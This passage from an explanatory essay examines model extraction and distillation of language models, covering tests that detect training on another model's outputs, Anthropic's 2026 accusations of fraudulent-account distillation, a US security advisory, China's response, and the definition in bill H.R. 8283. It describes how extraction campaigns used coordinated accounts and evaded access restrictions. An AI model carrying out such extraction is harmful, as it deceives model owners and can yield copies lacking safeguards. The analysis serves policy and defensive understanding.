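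A developer can also use the palimpsest test on their own model. If the test finds a correlation between the model and the training order they claim, that supports their account. The order has to come from the beginning of training, since a thief who fine-tuned a stolen model could truthfully produce the order of the fine-tuning data. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of training, though they needed 64 million tokens of text. They suggest that developers who don't want to reveal all their data test only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

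A developer accused of extraction because its model resembles the target can train a control model, under supervision, without querying the target. If the accuser's only evidence is that the accused model agrees with the target 95% of the time, and the control agrees just as often, the accuser has a weak case.

Records are less conclusive for the builder in case 4, who would also have to show the origin of the model that generated the pictures and labels. Developers who train on web crawls may not be able to show that none of the pages contained the target's answers.

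### Which cases the tests can separate

The company in the six cases sells an image classifier, so it couldn't use the language-model tests unchanged. For example, it might mark its answers by returning a wrong class for a small, secret share of pictures. The table assumes that comparable tests exist for its model.

| What the test detects | Cases 1, 2 and 5 (trained on the target's answers) | Cases 3 and 4 (no-query surrogates) |
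|---|---|---|
| Descent by fine-tuning | Not designed for these, but may flag a close copy | Should be negative, but shared data can cause false alarms |
| Dependence on the training run | Could be positive in principle; untested | Negative, apart from the stated error rate |
| Training on marked answers | Positive if enough of the answers carried the mark | Negative, apart from the stated error rate |

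The first two kinds of test are most useful for case 6, where the builder has the weights, and for models fine-tuned from stolen weights. Marked answers are the best way to separate cases 1, 2 and 5 from cases 3 and 4. This can fail in case 4 if the model that supplied the pictures and labels had itself learned from marked answers, because the builder's model might then carry the mark too.

No test in the table can separate case 1 from case 5, because marked labels leave the same mark in a surrogate no matter who requested them. The company could use a different key for each customer to show which customer's answers ended up in the surrogate. In case 5, that would identify the travel website, which had not trained any model. The company needs evidence from outside the model, such as account records, to find out who sent the queries and why.

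## Permission as part of the definition

In February 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude language models, used its account records to accuse three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and notes that AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It objects that these three companies had no permission, because they broke its terms of service and got around its restrictions on customers' locations.

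None of the formal definitions includes a condition about permission. In the definition by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for example, the adversary sends queries, receives labels and outputs a model. The consent of the target's owner does not affect whether the attack succeeds.

### "Distillation attack" as a policy term

Anthropic attributes about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It identified the companies mainly from internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so a single account may look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as large numbers of similar prompts that target one valuable capability. In its example, one prompt asking for data analysis with complete reasoning is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations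 from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

These patterns are evidence of the sender's purpose but not of missing permission, because a company distilling its own model would send much the same prompts.

Some of the uses Anthropic describes also differ from extraction as researchers define it. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns something from Claude, but its developer isn't trying to make it give Claude's answers. The formal definitions measure success by accuracy or fidelity. Anthropic doesn't report how closely any of the three companies' models matches Claude. Its notion of a "distillation attack" doesn't require a close match, but it does require a lack of permission, which the formal definitions don't.

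OpenAI made a similar accusation in the same month. It told the House of Representatives' select committee on China that people connected with DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs for training, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy followed on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its main claim, that foreign entities based mostly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memorandum imposes no penalties, but it commits the government to sharing information with US companies about "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation" and to exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

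In their advisory of 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies too accept distillation as a legitimate technique and base the accusation on unauthorised access and breaches of the US companies' terms. For example, they allege the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

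### China's reply

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer a request for comment on the advisory, according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, calling the accusations baseless (full translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said US companies' own reports show that those companies distil Chinese models extensively. It accused the US of a double standard, threatened countermeasures, and objected to "unfair terms" in some US companies' user agreements, including broad geographical restrictions.

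If permission is the criterion, training on another developer's model with permission differs from doing so without it, even when the training is identical. Thinking Machines, a US company, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which supports the ministry's point about the technique. But Moonshot had published that model's weights under a permissive licence, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

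The disagreement is then about who may set the terms. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese developer can't simply pay for permission. The ministry considers that unfair. A technical account of how the developer used Claude's answers wouldn't settle whether the ministry is right, because that depends on trade and security policy.

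### What the advisory shows

The advisory names the US models that each Chinese company used, which makes it more detailed than earlier government statements. The details also raise doubts about how the agencies use the word "distilled".

The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve US models from which DeepSeek took training data for "R1 and V3" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the original R1 can't have learned from at least eight of the twelve, which came out later. Those eight range from Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September.

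On a more charitable reading, the agencies' list covers the new versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, and the R1 from May could have learned from Claude 3.7. The agencies also group the sources for both models together, so some of the later source models may have contributed only to a later V3. This doesn't explain why they include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which both came out after mid-2025.

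In the technical sense, distillation is a relation between a particular teacher model and a particular student model. If the agencies don't specify which version of R1 or V3 was trained on which US model's answers, their list supports only the claim that DeepSeek collected answers from these models at some time. Doing so may well have broken the US companies' terms, but it doesn't establish that R1 is a copy of any of the models.

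The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published this model's weights in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, run and modify it. Moonshot could have run the model on its own computers and trained on its answers without an OpenAI account and without breaking the licence. That would be distillation, but it's hard to see how it would extract "restricted proprietary functionalities", as the agencies accuse the companies of doing.

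The agencies may have listed every US model whose outputs Moonshot had used, with or without permission, in which case the length of the list is a poor measure of the extent of the wrongdoing. If they meant that distilling GPT-oss-20b was itself malicious, they were no longer using permission as the criterion and could object only to who did the distilling. The first explanation seems more likely. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which needn't involve training on outputs.

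The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development work. A few months earlier, Just Security had observed that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. Scale alone doesn't show it either. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of US models' answers would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a small set of good examples can make a large difference, as the S1 collection did with 1,000 questions. A no-query control would help settle this, but outsiders can't retrain DeepSeek's models without the disputed data.

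The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest claim, since the figure had made DeepSeek famous. But DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

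The accusations could still be true. Anthropic gives more specific evidence, and says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers there. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it published a summary of its findings rather than the records. The case that the companies queried Claude on a large scale without permission is therefore fairly strong, but the public evidence about how much their models learned from it is weak.

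### The definition in H.R. 8283

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. The bill would require the government to identify foreign actors behind model extraction attacks and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Attackers it identified could face sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

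Supporters see it partly as a way to protect export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that China gets around limits on AI chips by distilling US models instead of training its own. The select committee wanted to go further and have the Commerce Department treat model extraction as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

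The bill defines a model extraction attack as the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to copy, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographical restrictions that the owner has put in place.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
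- It violates terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs or interactions to copy, develop, train or improve another model.

The bill defines a *closed-source* model as one whose owner keeps key technical information such as the weights private, sets terms for its use and offers access only through an API or another interface the owner controls. This excludes GPT-oss-20b and other open-weight models. The owner must also be a US person, a term that includes companies. If a US company secretly distilled a French or Chinese company's closed model, the definition wouldn't apply.

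The bill doesn't define *capabilities*. Its opening statement of principles gives model weights and architectures as examples, but someone who trains a model on another model's answers usually obtains neither. NIST's glossary has the same problem.

The three conditions apply to "such querying", although the sentence had mentioned only extracting until then. The most natural reading is that the drafters meant extraction through queries. On that reading, someone who steals the weights file has not carried out a model extraction attack, even though the opening statement describes acquiring weights through such attacks as a threat.

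The words about purpose are very broad. They don't require the second model to resemble the first, the developer to finish it, or any minimum number of queries. "Develop" might even cover an engineer who has Claude correct a training program's code, though it's doubtful whether that would count as "extracting" a capability.

Investigators may infer the purpose of the queries from the circumstances. The bill lists four kinds:

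- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries
- their concentration on specific capabilities
- the coordinated use of several accounts
- a correlation with the development timeline of another model

These resemble the signs Anthropic uses. For example, it confirmed its attribution to MiniMax by comparing the timing of the queries with the company's public product plans.

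Such evidence can mislead. Suppose a university group is training a mathematics model and wants to compare it with Claude. During the months of training, it sends Claude 10,000 similar problems and uses the answers only to calculate Claude's score. The volume, the narrow subject and the timing would all suggest extraction. Mistaking the group for a distiller could harm it even if nobody accused it, because the September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The group might then publish a score for Claude that was too low.

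The last part of the definition excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorisation. The opening statement calls authorised training "fundamentally distinct" from extraction attacks. That may be true legally, but both could use the same queries, answers and training program.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Hansen (2026) urged the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would require $35 million of spending by 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

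In June Huizenga offered the text again, as an amendment to a larger bill. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), puts the Secretary of Commerce instead of the Secretary of State in charge of the main assessment, but leaves the definition of an attack unchanged. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill, but the congressional sources don't confirm this. In December Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* named three China technology bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence legislation, and H.R. 8283 was not among them.

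### The six cases under the bill

Suppose the company in the six cases is American, its terms forbid customers from training other models on its answers, and the builder is a foreign company. The bill would then apply as follows.

| Case | Model extraction attack under H.R. 8283? |
|---|---|
| 1. Public photographs, labels from the target | Yes, because the builder breaks the terms |
| 2. Generated inputs, labels from the target | Yes, for the same reason |
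| 3. Public photographs and public labels | No, because the builder doesn't query the target |
| 4. Pictures and labels from an unrelated model | No, because the builder doesn't query the target |
| 5. Second-hand outputs | Unclear |
| 6. Stolen weights | Apparently not, because the thief doesn't query the target |

Cases 1 and 2 depend on the contract. If the terms didn't mention training and the builder used an honest account from a permitted country, none of the three conditions would apply, even though the surrogate would be the same.

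Case 5 is difficult because the travel website sends the queries and the builder trains the surrogate. One could treat the two steps as a single extraction, although the builder may never have accepted the company's terms. But the bill refers to "the purpose of querying", and the website only wanted labels for its photographs.

Logs bought from a reseller come closer to meeting the definition, since the reseller's accounts got around the owner's geographical restrictions, but the customers who wrote the prompts also had an innocent purpose. The bill has a separate category for resellers, the "fraudulent account network provider", which covers foreign entities that knowingly provide account access to customers whom the owner's location rules exclude. This category doesn't mention the sale of logs.

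The gap in case 6 probably matters little in practice, because laws on trade secrets and computer crime already cover a break-in. But it shows that the bill uses "extraction" more narrowly than its opening statement suggests.

### Terms of service as a criterion

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado supports the bill but argues that the definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and may forbid things that pose little or no security risk.

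For example, suppose a researcher in Kenya trains a spam filter on 500 answers from a US company's model, as the company's terms allow. A month later the company forbids training any other model on its model's answers, and the researcher then makes a second filter in the same way. The second filter would meet the bill's third condition, and the government could identify the researcher as an attacker. The Secretary of Commerce would then have to publish the researcher's name, while the President would decide whether to impose sanctions. Just Security defends that discretion because it gives the government something to bargain with, but even without sanctions, a wrongly listed researcher would have been publicly called an attacker.

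Maldonado proposes defining the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. She also wants the definition to explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development, and she wants a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. Her definition would still cover the fraudulent accounts and systematic queries that Anthropic alleges.

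It would not cover a company that opens one account in its own name, pays its bills and sends 20 million queries in breach of the terms. That is a large gap, because this company would be doing what most research papers on extraction describe.

The argument for relying on terms of service is that permitted and forbidden distillation can be technically identical, in which case only the owner's decision separates them. Owners normally state that decision in the terms, which a customer can read before sending a query. The third condition is also narrower than Maldonado suggests, since it applies only to terms that specifically forbid using outputs to build or improve another model. Sharing a password would not meet it, though it might meet one of the other two conditions.

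This is a good argument for using the terms to decide whether copying was authorised, but a weaker one for letting a breach lead to sanctions. When a customer breaks a contract, the other party can usually close the account or sue for damages. Freezing a company's assets is a much heavier penalty, and a private company shouldn't be able to extend it to new conduct by editing the terms on its website. The bill could keep its broad definition for collecting information about extraction, but require fraud or large-scale extraction before anyone goes on the list or faces sanctions.

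### Companies that trained on other people's work

The companies making the accusations also trained their models on other people's material without permission. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over the use of its articles.

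This isn't a very effective reply to a particular accusation. If MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers, it did so regardless of what Anthropic had done with books.

Permission is harder to defend as a general principle. AI companies have argued that they may train on published writing without asking each author, and a competitor could say the same about model answers it finds on the internet. The companies might reply that their customers accepted a contract, while readers of a website usually didn't. But many websites also have terms that forbid automated copying. If breaking a company's terms is enough to turn training into an attack, a developer that ignored those websites' terms has done something similar.

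Collecting a model's answers still differs from collecting a novelist's books, which are finished works the novelist chose to publish, because the collector can choose the questions and obtain exactly the material needed to train a rival. Using thousands of false accounts is also deceptive, unlike reading a public page. The comparison therefore does little to weaken the bill's condition about fraudulent credentials. It mainly weakens the condition about terms of service, which gives some support to Maldonado's proposal.

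### Extraction with the owner's consent

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues trained their own target models on Amazon's service and then extracted them. Because they had created the models, they hardly needed anyone else's permission to copy them. If the technical definition required a lack of permission, it would exclude their experiment, which is one of the best-known extraction attacks. It would also exclude any test in which a company hires researchers to find out how easily someone could copy its model.

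Permission also has no effect on anything a researcher measures. Suppose the builder in case 1 breaks the company's terms, the company sues, and they settle with a licence backdated to the first query. The settlement doesn't change the surrogate's weights, its accuracy, its fidelity, the difference between it and a no-query control, or the result of a watermark test.

Some dangers don't depend on permission either. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. A student model trained under a licence could also lack them if its developer didn't add them.

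Researchers can define extraction by how someone makes the copy, and state separately whether the owner agreed. One difficulty with leaving permission out of the definition is that security researchers classify extraction as a breach of confidentiality, and a company that distils its own model has not suffered one. The word "attack" also suggests an adversary acting against somebody's wishes. But these facts concern the relationship between the copy's builder and the model's owner, which researchers can already describe in the threat model.

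Permission belongs in the legal definition of a model extraction attack but not in the technical one. A law has to include it because the law's purpose is to decide whom to punish. Without that condition, H.R. 8283 would count a company's routine compression of its own model as an attack.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two representatives introduced on 22 October 2026, would have NIST work with industry to define "AI distillation attacks" and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). NIST's existing definition of model extraction doesn't mention permission. If the bill passes, NIST could keep that definition for the technical process and add lack of authorisation only when defining the attack.
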